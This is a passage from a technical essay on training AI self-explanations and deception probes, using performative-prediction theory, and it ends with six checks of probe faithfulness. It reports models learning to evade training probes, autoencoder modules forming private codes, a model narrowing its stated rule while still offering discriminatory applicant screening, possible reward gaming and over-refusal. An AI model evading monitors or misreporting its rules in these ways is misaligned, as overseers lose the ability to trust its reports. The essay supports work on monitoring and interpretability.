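Guo and colleagues hypothesize that coupling requires the labels to stay close to the model's current behavior throughout training. They tested this on Hint-MMLU, first by varying the anchor strength λ over five orders of magnitude. Once λ reached about 0.005, explanations matched current behavior better than original behavior, and the gap persisted at higher values. The model's behavior also became much more stable near that value. A weak anchor was therefore enough, but because the labels described the original behavior, this experiment can't show whether the model had to stay close to that behavior or only to the labels.

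To separate the two, they made new labels from the current model's behaviour at every gradient step, keeping a share ν correct and replacing the rest with randomly chosen wrong answers. Of these experiments, this online relabelling comes closest to repeated refitting. It resembles repeated gradient descent in performative prediction, where each small update uses data from the latest model. The comparison is loose because the theory separates the predictor from the population it predicts, whereas here each update that trains the explanations also changes the weights that produce the behaviour.

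Coupling appeared when at least 70% of the labels were correct. At 60% or below, the explanations matched neither the current nor the original behavior well. The difference came from how well the labels agreed with the current model, since the model's agreement with its original behavior stayed at about 50% whatever the share of correct labels.

It isn't obvious why the explanations fail when 60% of the labels are correct. If the wrong labels are spread evenly over the other three options, each appears only about 13% of the time, so the correct label is still the most common. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, may be part of the reason. Guo and colleagues used five times their usual rate in this experiment because at the usual rate even many wrong labels barely harmed the explanations. The 70% threshold is therefore specific to this setup.

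Results with another model's labels also suggest that the threshold can be lower. Guo and colleagues replaced some or all of Qwen's labels with labels describing Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, while still anchoring the behavior to Qwen. The two models' labels agree on only 53% of examples. Even when trained on Llama's labels alone, Qwen explained its own behavior better than it explained the behavior of the original Qwen or Llama, but its accuracy on itself fell from 88% to 69%. A developer could therefore reuse explanations from a similar model, with some loss of accuracy.

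Guo and colleagues count their learning-rate sweep as evidence against the hypothesis. They tried six rates from 5 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴ and found no coupling at the lowest. As the rate rose, the behavior moved further from the labels. Under the hypothesis this should have weakened the effect, but the gap between the two scores widened. They suggest that large updates may push the model to reuse its existing answering computation for explanations.

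Another sweep suggests that LoRA rank also matters. LoRA reduces the compute needed for training by adding small matrices to a model and updating only those, and their *rank* limits how complex the changes can be. The model's behavior drifted at every rank, but coupling appeared only at rank 96 and above. Staying close to the labels is therefore not sufficient, and perhaps not always necessary.

The gap between the two scores is also a poor guide for choosing settings. At high learning rates, both scores fell, and the gap widened because the match with the original behaviour fell faster than the match with current behaviour. A developer who wants faithful explanations should look at the match with current behaviour instead.

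The labels also need variety. If a model refuses nearly every harmful request regardless of the user's role, almost every label is "would not change", and the model can learn to write that without examining anything. In the Refusal task, the role so rarely turned compliance into refusal that the model never learned to report such cases.

### Rewarding explanations

Reinforcement learning can also improve explanations in the model's own words. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) inserted either a random word or a biased remark, such as "My teacher believes the answer is A", into a question. They counted an explanation as faithful if it mentioned an insertion that changed the model's decision, or left out one that didn't. Faithful explanations received a reward of 1 and all others 0. They trained the model with GRPO, sampling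 16 explanations per prompt.

They measured faithfulness as the correlation between whether an insertion changed the decision and whether the explanation mentioned it, where 1 is perfect and 0 means no relation. Half of the examples had insertions that changed the original model's decision, so a model that always or never mentioned the insertion would score 0. The table gives the results for models trained and tested on the same kind of insertion.

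| Model and insertion | Before, held-out questions | After, held-out questions | Before, other datasets | After, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B, random word | 0.05 | 0.54 | −0.07 | 0.07 |
| Llama3.1-8B, biased remark | 0.04 | 0.66 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3-8B, random word | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Qwen3-8B, biased remark | 0.06 | 0.61 | 0.05 | 0.69 |

All four models improved on held-out questions from the training datasets. If errors are evenly balanced, a correlation of 0.66 means that mention and influence agree in about 83% of cases. On other datasets, only Qwen with biased remarks did well, although Cheah and colleagues describe the generalization as consistent. After training on random words, the correlations on those datasets stayed close to zero.

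The labels may also have gone out of date. Cheah and colleagues used the original model to compute whether each insertion changed the decision, and didn't update these labels during training. They warn that part of the improvement may come from the model's decisions drifting toward the old labels. Suppose an explanation mentioned a remark that didn't change the trained model's decision on a new question. If the decision later drifted so that the remark did change it, the explanation would become correct even though disclosure hadn't improved.

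They didn't measure this drift, and they describe the evaluation inconsistently. In one place they say they compared the explanations with the trained model's decisions, and in another with the original model's. If they used the original model's decisions, the scores show that the models learned to explain how they behaved before training. Guo and colleagues' unanchored model did the same.

Cheah and colleagues propose recomputing the labels at every step while keeping the two kinds of example balanced. When half the insertions are influential, explanations that never mention them get an average reward of 0.5. If training changed the model so that only 10% of insertions still affected its decision, the same explanations would get 0.9. Without rebalancing, the average reward could therefore rise even if the labels were accurate and the explanations had not improved.

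*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) does refresh its labels, for up to six rounds. In each round, the model reasons through a question that contains a cue, such as a professor's opinion, and also answers the question without it. A second model, the *simulator*, reads the reasoning and predicts the answer without the cue. The reasoning counts as faithful if the prediction is right. Otherwise, the model rewrites its reasoning to acknowledge the cue's influence, and training favors the successful rewrites over the originals. The next round starts with new answers and labels.

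Repeatedly refitting the labels in this way raised a monitor's score for detecting the influence of cues by 35 points. The score balances missed influences against false reports. The gain was only 2 points for more general changes to the question, such as replacing "most" with "least". The improvement also did not carry over to cues that argue against an answer instead of for it.

The model writes its reasoning before its answer, so training on the reasoning could easily change the answer. Hase and Potts included many of the model's own answers to the cue-free questions in the training data to keep those answers stable.

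### Changing the behavior to fit the explanation

A developer may instead want the behavior to change. If a model states that it refuses discriminatory requests but complies with them, the statement is the better policy. Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-CTRL*, trained models in both directions. The model writes an explanation m in response to a question q about itself, and separately gives an answer y to a related request x. A score φ measures how well the explanation and the answer agree, and each update follows the average of

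φ · ∇log p(y|x) + φ · ∇log p(m|q)

The first term makes answers that agree with the explanations more likely, and the second makes explanations that agree with the answers more likely. *Behavior training* keeps only the first term and anchors the explanations, while *explanation training* keeps only the second and anchors the answers. Both draw new samples from the current model during training, so their targets never come from an old checkpoint.

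In one experiment, Pres and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to imitate flips of 100 biased coins and then to state a coin's probability of heads. They then trained only these explanations, using 40 coins for which the model had seen flips but no stated probabilities. Each stated probability was scored by the average log-probability it gave to the model's own flips. On ten other coins, the stated probabilities accounted for 64% of the variation in the model's actual rates of heads, up from 24% before this training.

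The anchor on the flips matters because the model could also raise this score by changing the flips. If it flips a fair coin and reports a probability of 0.5, the score is log 0.5, or about −0.69. If it produces heads every time and reports a probability of 1, the score is 0, the highest possible. Both reports are accurate, but the model gets more reward by making its flips predictable. This is only a possibility in *Self-CTRL*, because Pres and colleagues didn't train the flips to raise the score.

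In the other experiment, the model described when it refuses requests, and eight judges rated whether its responses followed its description. A single Llama model played all the judges, each with a different ethical outlook. Gemini-2.5-Flash then used the descriptions to write requests that the model should refuse. The model refused 36% of these requests before training and 92% after explanation training. Behavior training reduced the success rate of harmful requests on the HarmBench test from 15% to 0.5%, but raised refusals of harmless requests from 1% to 10%.

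Behavior training also raised the judges' ratings of consistency. But after behavior training, Gemini was worse at predicting whether the model would refuse a borderline request when it saw the model's explanations than when it didn't. After explanation training, Gemini did much better with them. High consistency ratings from the judges used in training therefore didn't guarantee that the explanations would help an outside model predict behavior.

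Explanation training could make the model's stated rule agree with its behaviour by narrowing the rule. One user asked the model to check applicants' statements for signs that those from minority backgrounds might struggle with a university's "traditional values". The original model's stated rule excluded discriminatory content, but the model offered to do the analysis. After explanation training it still offered to help, but its stated rule now excluded only things like suicide instructions and recipes for explosives. All eight judges found the response consistent with the rule. The new rule describes the model's behaviour more accurately, and a careful reader can infer from it that the model may comply. But it doesn't mention discrimination, the subject of the request.

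In early attempts, the explanations often collapsed to "be safe" in every situation, which is compatible with almost any behavior. Pres and colleagues countered this with prompts that ask for specific conditions and with judges likely to disagree about vague rules. They also rewarded the model for avoiding needless refusals, because a model that refuses everything and says so is perfectly consistent. These measures work only if the model refuses some of the training requests and accepts others. Qwen3-8B complied with so many of them that a vague rule could score as well as a specific one.

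## Telling a faithful stable point from a self-consistent one

If refitting returns the same probe, we know only that no other probe of the same kind fits the current model's labelled answers better. The best linear probe can still miss a lie that the model represents nonlinearly, and a probe that fits incorrect labels perfectly repeats their errors. With good labels, though, a stable readout can be more accurate than the readout with the lowest performative risk.

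### Accuracy at the stable point and at the optimum

In the coin example, with μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.3, a readout of θ makes the true value 0.1 + 0.3θ. At the stable point, the readout and the true value are both 0.143. When the mark is +1, the forecast is 64.3% heads, and the coin lands heads 64.3% of the time. At the performative optimum, the readout is 0.25 but the true value is 0.175. When the mark is +1, the forecast is then 75% heads, but the coin lands heads 67.5% of the time.

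To see why the less accurate forecast has the lower loss, let q be the forecast and p the true chance. The average squared loss is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first term is the randomness of the toss, which remains even when the forecast is exactly right. The second is the forecast's error. At the stable point the two terms are 0.2296 and 0, and at the optimum they are 0.2194 and 0.0056. The optimum has the lower total loss because the tosses are less random there, which lowers the first term by 0.0102, more than the forecast's error adds.

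With self-defeating feedback, the error has the opposite sign. For the reversed coin, the optimal readout is 0.0625, but the true value under that readout is 0.081, because understating the coin's bias leaves more of it in place. In the worked example, the gentler probe that beat the stable one also had a slope too small for the data it produced.

A rule for scoring forecasts is *proper* if forecasters do best, on average, by reporting what they believe. Squared and logarithmic loss are both proper. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, showed that every strictly proper rule can lose this property when the report influences the outcome. They call a report a *fixed point* if it equals the probability that results from making it. For any probability strictly between 0 and 1, they constructed a case where it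 is the only fixed point but another report scores higher. They also proved that, under mild conditions, if the outcome's probability is a randomly chosen smooth function of the report, a best-scoring report strictly between 0 and 1 is almost never a fixed point.

For squared loss and two outcomes, their bound on the error is the strength of the response multiplied by the forecast's distance from 50%. For the coin this is 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.075, which is exactly the error at the optimum. They also simulated 948 random responses with five possible outcomes. The straight-line distance between the best-scoring report and the probabilities it produced was 0.10 on average.

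Changing the scoring rule helps only a little. With two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues can make the error arbitrarily small, but their rule then penalizes mistakes very unevenly. With a response of 0.3 and a permitted error of 0.01, it penalizes a small mistake near a probability of 2/3 about 34 times as heavily as the same mistake near 1/2. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small for every response of a given strength.

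### Why refitting finds accurate readouts

A better remedy is to stop optimizing the effect on the outcome. Treutlein and Hudson analyzed forecasters that improve their prediction while treating the outcome's probability as a constant. Programmers do this with a *stop-gradient*, an instruction to ignore one quantity's dependence on another when computing an update. If f(p) is the probability that results from forecast p, the update is then proportional to

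f(p) − p

It is zero only when the forecast is accurate. They proved that under a strictly proper scoring rule, a forecast is performatively stable exactly when it is a fixed point. Repeated refitting, which takes the current tosses as given, has the same effect as a stop-gradient. It produces an accurate forecast, but with a higher performative risk.

A developer can undo this protection without noticing. Treutlein and Hudson point out that a search over training settings favors methods that influence the outcome if it selects for low accumulated loss. Suppose a developer trains ten models, each against a different probe, and keeps the probe with the lowest loss on the model trained against it. The developer is then searching for the performative optimum, even though no gradient passes through the models' training. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) lists other routes, including economic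 competition between predictors and models that choose a prediction by searching for the highest expected score.

Hudson's example shows the harm this could do. A hospital gives extra care to patients whose predicted chance of dying is above 70%. Some patients have a 90% chance of dying without extra care and a 20% chance with it. The best-scoring prediction for them is exactly 70%, which is off by 20 points and leaves them without the care. Any higher prediction triggers the care and is then off by more than 50 points. Hudson proposes having several predictors forecast the result of each possible action, and scoring each predictor on its accuracy minus the average accuracy of the others. A predictor then gains nothing by steering the hospital toward a more predictable action, because the others' task gets easier too. As far as published work shows, nobody has tried this with probes.

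When several forecasts would be accurate, accuracy also doesn't determine which one we get. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper's forecast of a bank run affects whether customers withdraw their money, and forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all accurate once published. If the newspaper repeatedly replaced its forecast with the probability of a run that resulted from publishing it, starting just below 60% would lead to 10%, and starting just above 60% would lead to 90%. Both forecasts are faithful, but the bank would much prefer the first.

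### The distance between stable points and optima

When feedback is weak, the choice between a stable point and an optimum matters less. In Theorem 4.3, Perdomo and colleagues proved that

‖θ_PO − θ_PS‖ ≤ 2Lε/γ

if the loss is γ-strongly convex and changes by at most L per unit of change in a data point. For the coin, γ is 2, and L is 1 if θ stays between 0 and 1/2, so the two points can be at most 0.3 apart. The actual distance is 0.107. A heavier penalty on the weights raises γ and brings the points closer, but Oesterheld and colleagues note that a scoring rule with such a penalty is no longer proper. It favors inaccurate reports even when there is no feedback at all.

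The bound can also be too loose to be of any use. *Outside the Echo Chamber* gives an example in which each predictor θ produces a single data point z = εθ, and the loss is

−βθz + (γ/2)θ²

Let β = γ = 1, ε = 0.8 and −1 ≤ θ ≤ 1. Each refit multiplies θ by 0.8, so a start at 1 gives 0.8, 0.64 and 0.512, approaching the only stable point, 0. The performative risk, −0.3θ², rises from −0.3 to −0.192 and −0.123 and is highest at 0. Each refit lowers the loss on the current data, but once the data change in response, the loss is higher than before the refit. The bound here is 1.6, although every allowed predictor is within 1 of the stable point.

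This happens in the example whenever ε is between γ/(2β) and γ/β, a range in which the contraction theorem guarantees convergence.

However, a high performative risk is not evidence that a readout is unfaithful. The stable probe in the worked example with r = 4 had an AUROC of only 0.79, but it was the best linear fit to correct labels. Performative risk measures how informative a readout is on the model it helps to produce, while the readout's faithfulness depends on where the labels come from.

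### Labels that come from the tool

So far, somebody has looked at every toss of the coin. Suppose that someone now checks only a share w of the tosses, and the forecast supplies the other labels by marking tosses as heads with the forecast probability. Refitting then gives

new θ = w(0.1 + 0.3θ) + (1 − w)θ

If w = 0, the new θ always equals the old one, so every readout is stable. A readout of 0.25 stays at 0.25, although the true value is 0.175, and a readout of 0.4 stays at 0.4, although the true value is 0.22. Both readouts match their labels, so the developer would not detect either error by checking the fit.

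If w = 0.1, the rule becomes 0.01 + 0.93θ, and the only stable readout is 0.143. One independent label in ten is enough to make the end point accurate, but each round closes only 7% of the gap, compared with 70% when every label is independent. Starting from 0.25, the readout takes 33 rounds to come within 0.01 of the stable point. The first refit moves it by only 0.0075, so a developer who stops once a round changes the readout by less than 0.01 would stop after that refit, with the readout still 0.07 too high. Dividing the change by the share of the gap that each round closes gives an estimate of the distance that remained before the refit, which here is 0.0075/0.07, or 0.107.

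The independent labels can be wrong too. If the checker overstates the value by 0.07, the readout settles where

θ = 0.17 + 0.3θ

which is 0.243. The true value there is 0.173. The readout is 0.07 too high, and the coin itself has moved from 0.143 to 0.173 in response to it. Since w has dropped out of the equation, more labels from the same checker would only get the loop to the wrong answer faster. The judge who lets half-truths pass has this kind of bias, with the opposite sign.

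Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, studied a similar mixture, in which people label m new examples per round and the latest model labels k. They allowed for fitting errors, which the calculation above leaves out. If a newly fitted model's bias differs from that of its training data by at most δ, they proved, the total bias never exceeds

((m + k)/m) · δ

With one human label in ten, the accumulated error can reach ten times δ. The theorem assumes that the model doesn't affect which inputs appear or how people label them, so it doesn't cover a coin that responds to its forecast. But the coin behaves similarly. If w = 0.1 and each refit adds 0.005 to θ, the readout settles at 0.214, which is 0.05 above the true value.

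The error can be much larger if the tool reports only the likeliest label instead of probabilities. Taori and Hashimoto describe pictures of health workers who could be either doctors or nurses, with nurses twice as common in the data. A classifier that picks the likelier label tags every new picture as a nurse, while one that samples labels in proportion to their probability keeps the share of nurses at two thirds. In the coin example, if the forecast labels every unchecked toss with the likelier side and w = 0.1, the readout settles at 0.474, although the true value is 0.242. The usual accuracy figures may not reveal this problem. In one of Taori and Hashimoto's experiments, retraining made an image classifier both more accurate and more biased.

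For a deception probe, w depends on how much the readout influences the labels, regardless of who writes them. If a human reviewer supplies every label but sees the probe's score before reading each answer and follows it nine times out of ten, w is about 0.1.

### Two modules trained to agree

Natural language autoencoders train a readout without any independent labels. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026), from Anthropic, introduced them to turn activations into English. One language model, the *verbalizer*, receives an activation vector and writes a few short passages about it. A second, the *reconstructor*, reads only those passages and is trained to reproduce the vector. The verbalizer is rewarded when the reconstruction is close, while the reconstructor learns to make better use of the passages.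 The model under study stays fixed, so the training loop runs between the verbalizer and the reconstructor.

The autoencoders are scored on the share of the variation in activations that their reconstructions capture. Always guessing the average vector scores 0, and a perfect reconstruction scores 1. The autoencoders for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues state that nothing in the objective requires the text to be readable or related in meaning to the activation. In some early runs, the text turned into gibberish while the score rose. They prevented this by first training both modules on summaries written by Claude and then adding a KL penalty that keeps the verbalizer close to that style.

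Because a high score couldn't establish that the explanations were true, the researchers looked for other evidence. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian, the explanations indicated that the model took the user for a Russian speaker. The researchers then found faulty training data that paired translated prompts with untranslated responses. In another test, they edited an explanation of a half-written couplet, changing the planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse". They converted both versions into activations and added the difference to the model's activations. About half the time, the model changed its rhyme to match.

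They also checked claims about the input text, which anyone can compare with the text itself. Many of these claims were false, and the share of false claims stayed roughly flat as reconstruction improved. Deleting true claims from an explanation hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to identify individual false claims.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that we should expect this. To reconstruct an activation, the text has to identify the state, but it doesn't have to describe correctly what the state does. In their example, an explanation links a state to apologetic vocabulary and adds that the model is choosing to break bad news gently. The link to apologetic vocabulary may be enough to reconstruct the activation. Replacing the claim about the model's choice with a false one would change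 the score only to the extent that the new wording changed the reconstructed vector.

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) measured how much the score depends on specific claims. Using an autoencoder released for the open model Qwen-2.5-7B, the paper changed one claim at a time to a false alternative and checked whether reconstruction got worse, which happened for only about 2% of 1,517 claims. The test isn't very sensitive, since a related check detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. If the claim test misses as much, the corrected figure would still be about 7%. The gist of the text seems to account for most of the score.

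Dingeto also trained small autoencoders on artificial stories in which he knew what each activation contained. In all five standard runs, the two modules developed private codes, meaning false statements that the reconstructor had learned to rely on. A separately trained reconstructor did not rely on most of these statements but still relied on the true ones. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found little sign of hidden codes in their own autoencoders, based on the fact that reconstruction still worked after the text was paraphrased or translated into French. But a paraphrase of a false statement is still false, so their test would miss the kind of code Dingeto found. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) builds an outside reader into its method. Its system reconstructs the source text from an activation, and a separate frozen model then answers questions about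 the reconstructed text.

In an experiment close to training a model on its own readout, Dingeto trained the model under study to move its activations toward their own reconstructions. Such training can improve agreement with the readout just by removing from the activations whatever the readout leaves out, and it did so here. New probes could no longer recover facts that had been readable before, although the model predicted text as well as before. Nothing outside the loop corrected the model, as with w = 0.

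He got better results by training the model to keep chosen facts readable, using labels taken from the text itself, such as whether a particular word had recently appeared. On Pythia-160M, a small language model, new probes then detected the chosen words with an AUROC of at least 0.95, compared with 0.77–0.80 without this training. The method covers only facts that the developer chooses in advance and can label automatically, and deception is hard to label that way.

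### Six checks on a settled loop

Suppose the deception loop from the app example has stopped changing, and the developer wants to know whether the probe is faithful. The following six tests, run in this order, rule out different failures, though no single test can settle the question.

**1. Fresh independent labels.** The developer asks the trained model new questions and has someone compare a random sample of its answers with the internal log. The sample has to include answers with low deception scores, because any lies the probe missed would be among them. This check shows when the probe's scores no longer match the model's behavior, but it can miss rare lies. A sample of 200 answers has about a 2% chance of containing no undetected lies if they make up 2% of all answers, and a 37% chance if they make up 0.5%. The check also misses lies the labeller can't recognize, and it can't show why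 the model lied.

**2. Held-out probes.** Next, the developer scores the same answers with probes that were built before training but not used in it. If these probes flag lies that the training probe misses, the model has probably learned to evade that one probe. The held-out probes will miss the lies too if they share the training probe's blind spot, which is likely if all the probes were built from the same examples. A poor result is also hard to interpret. Dingeto found that probes fitted to a model at one point in ordinary training fell to nearly chance within 1,500 further steps, even though the information was still there. The developer therefore needs a comparison model that had the same training without the probe.

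**3. Refitted probes.** A new probe, fitted on the trained model's activations with the fresh labels and tested on other answers, shows whether the activations still contain the information. If the new probe works and the old ones don't, the old ones are out of date. In Dingeto's experiments, a simple linear correction between old and new activations restored the old probes in all nine cases, without any labels. For other tools, the equivalent check is whether the old tool still works. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) reused autoencoders, without retraining them, on lightly finetuned models, and reconstruction became noticeably worse only for the largest model. Refitting can't correct a mistake in the labels, because the new probe learns it too. It also can't distinguish information the model uses from information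 that is merely present.

**4. Causal interventions.** To find out whether the model uses what the probe reads, the developer changes the activations along the probe's direction and checks whether the model becomes more or less likely to deny the incident. As a control, the developer makes a change of the same size in a random direction. The test detects a readout that is accurate but irrelevant to behavior. Dingeto's model had such a readout. Changing the activations that held the facts he had made readable barely affected the output.

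A successful intervention may not settle what a state means. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited "reward" to "penalty" in explanations of a prompt that rewarded even numbers, and the resulting change in activations made the model choose odd numbers more often. They take this as evidence of what the model believed about its reward. Šekrst and Geld reply that the state could equally be a representation of the instructions or a tendency toward certain outputs. A failed intervention is also inconclusive, because the developer may have chosen the wrong layer. Replacing the activation outright in the couplet test had no effect on Opus 4.6, but worked on Claude Haiku 3.5 at a layer where earlier research had located the planning.

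If the readout is a written explanation, the developer can change the prompt instead, for example by removing the note about the finance chief. Researchers disagree about what this establishes. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue that such tests only compare a model's outputs with each other. Agreement between outputs is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024) replies that if removing part of the input changes the model's answers, the model's reasoning does depend on that part. It adds that tests of a model's internals can also mislead. Both points seem right. Changing the prompt can confirm that the note influenced the denial, but testing a claim about the computation between the two requires intervening on the activations.

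**5. Judges blind to the readout.** The fresh labels are only as independent as the people or models that supply them. In Berlin in the early 1900s, a horse called Clever Hans convinced a commission of experts that he could do arithmetic by tapping out answers with his hoof. As Šekrst and Geld recount, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans was reading the questioner's posture and failed whenever the questioner didn't know the answer. To check whether the probe's scores influence the judges in a similar way, the developer should have some answers labelled twice, once by judges who see the scores and once by judges who don't, with answers from the trained and original models mixed together. If the two sets of labels differ, the readout has been influencing the labels used to check it. Blinding doesn't help with mistakes the judges would make anyway, such as accepting a well-phrased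 half-truth.

**6. A further round.** The developer trains against the refitted probe, refits again, and compares the old and new probes' scores on the same answers. The developer also needs independent labels for new answers from the latest model. This catches a probe that was accurate only until training began to act on it, and a loop that hasn't settled. An unchanged readout is weak evidence of faithfulness on its own, because the readout also stays the same in a loop that produces its own labels.

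The developer can learn more by starting a second loop from a deliberately altered readout. If two coin forecasts start 0.3 apart, one refit leaves them 0.3 apart when all the labels come from the forecast, 0.279 apart when a tenth are independent, and 0.09 apart when all are independent. A persistent difference suggests the readout is supplying its own labels, although it can also mean the loop has several accurate end points, as in the bank run. If the two loops converge, the labels are pulling the readout toward something outside it. Two loops with the same biased checker would also converge, at 0.243, so the developer still needs a second source of labels with different biases.
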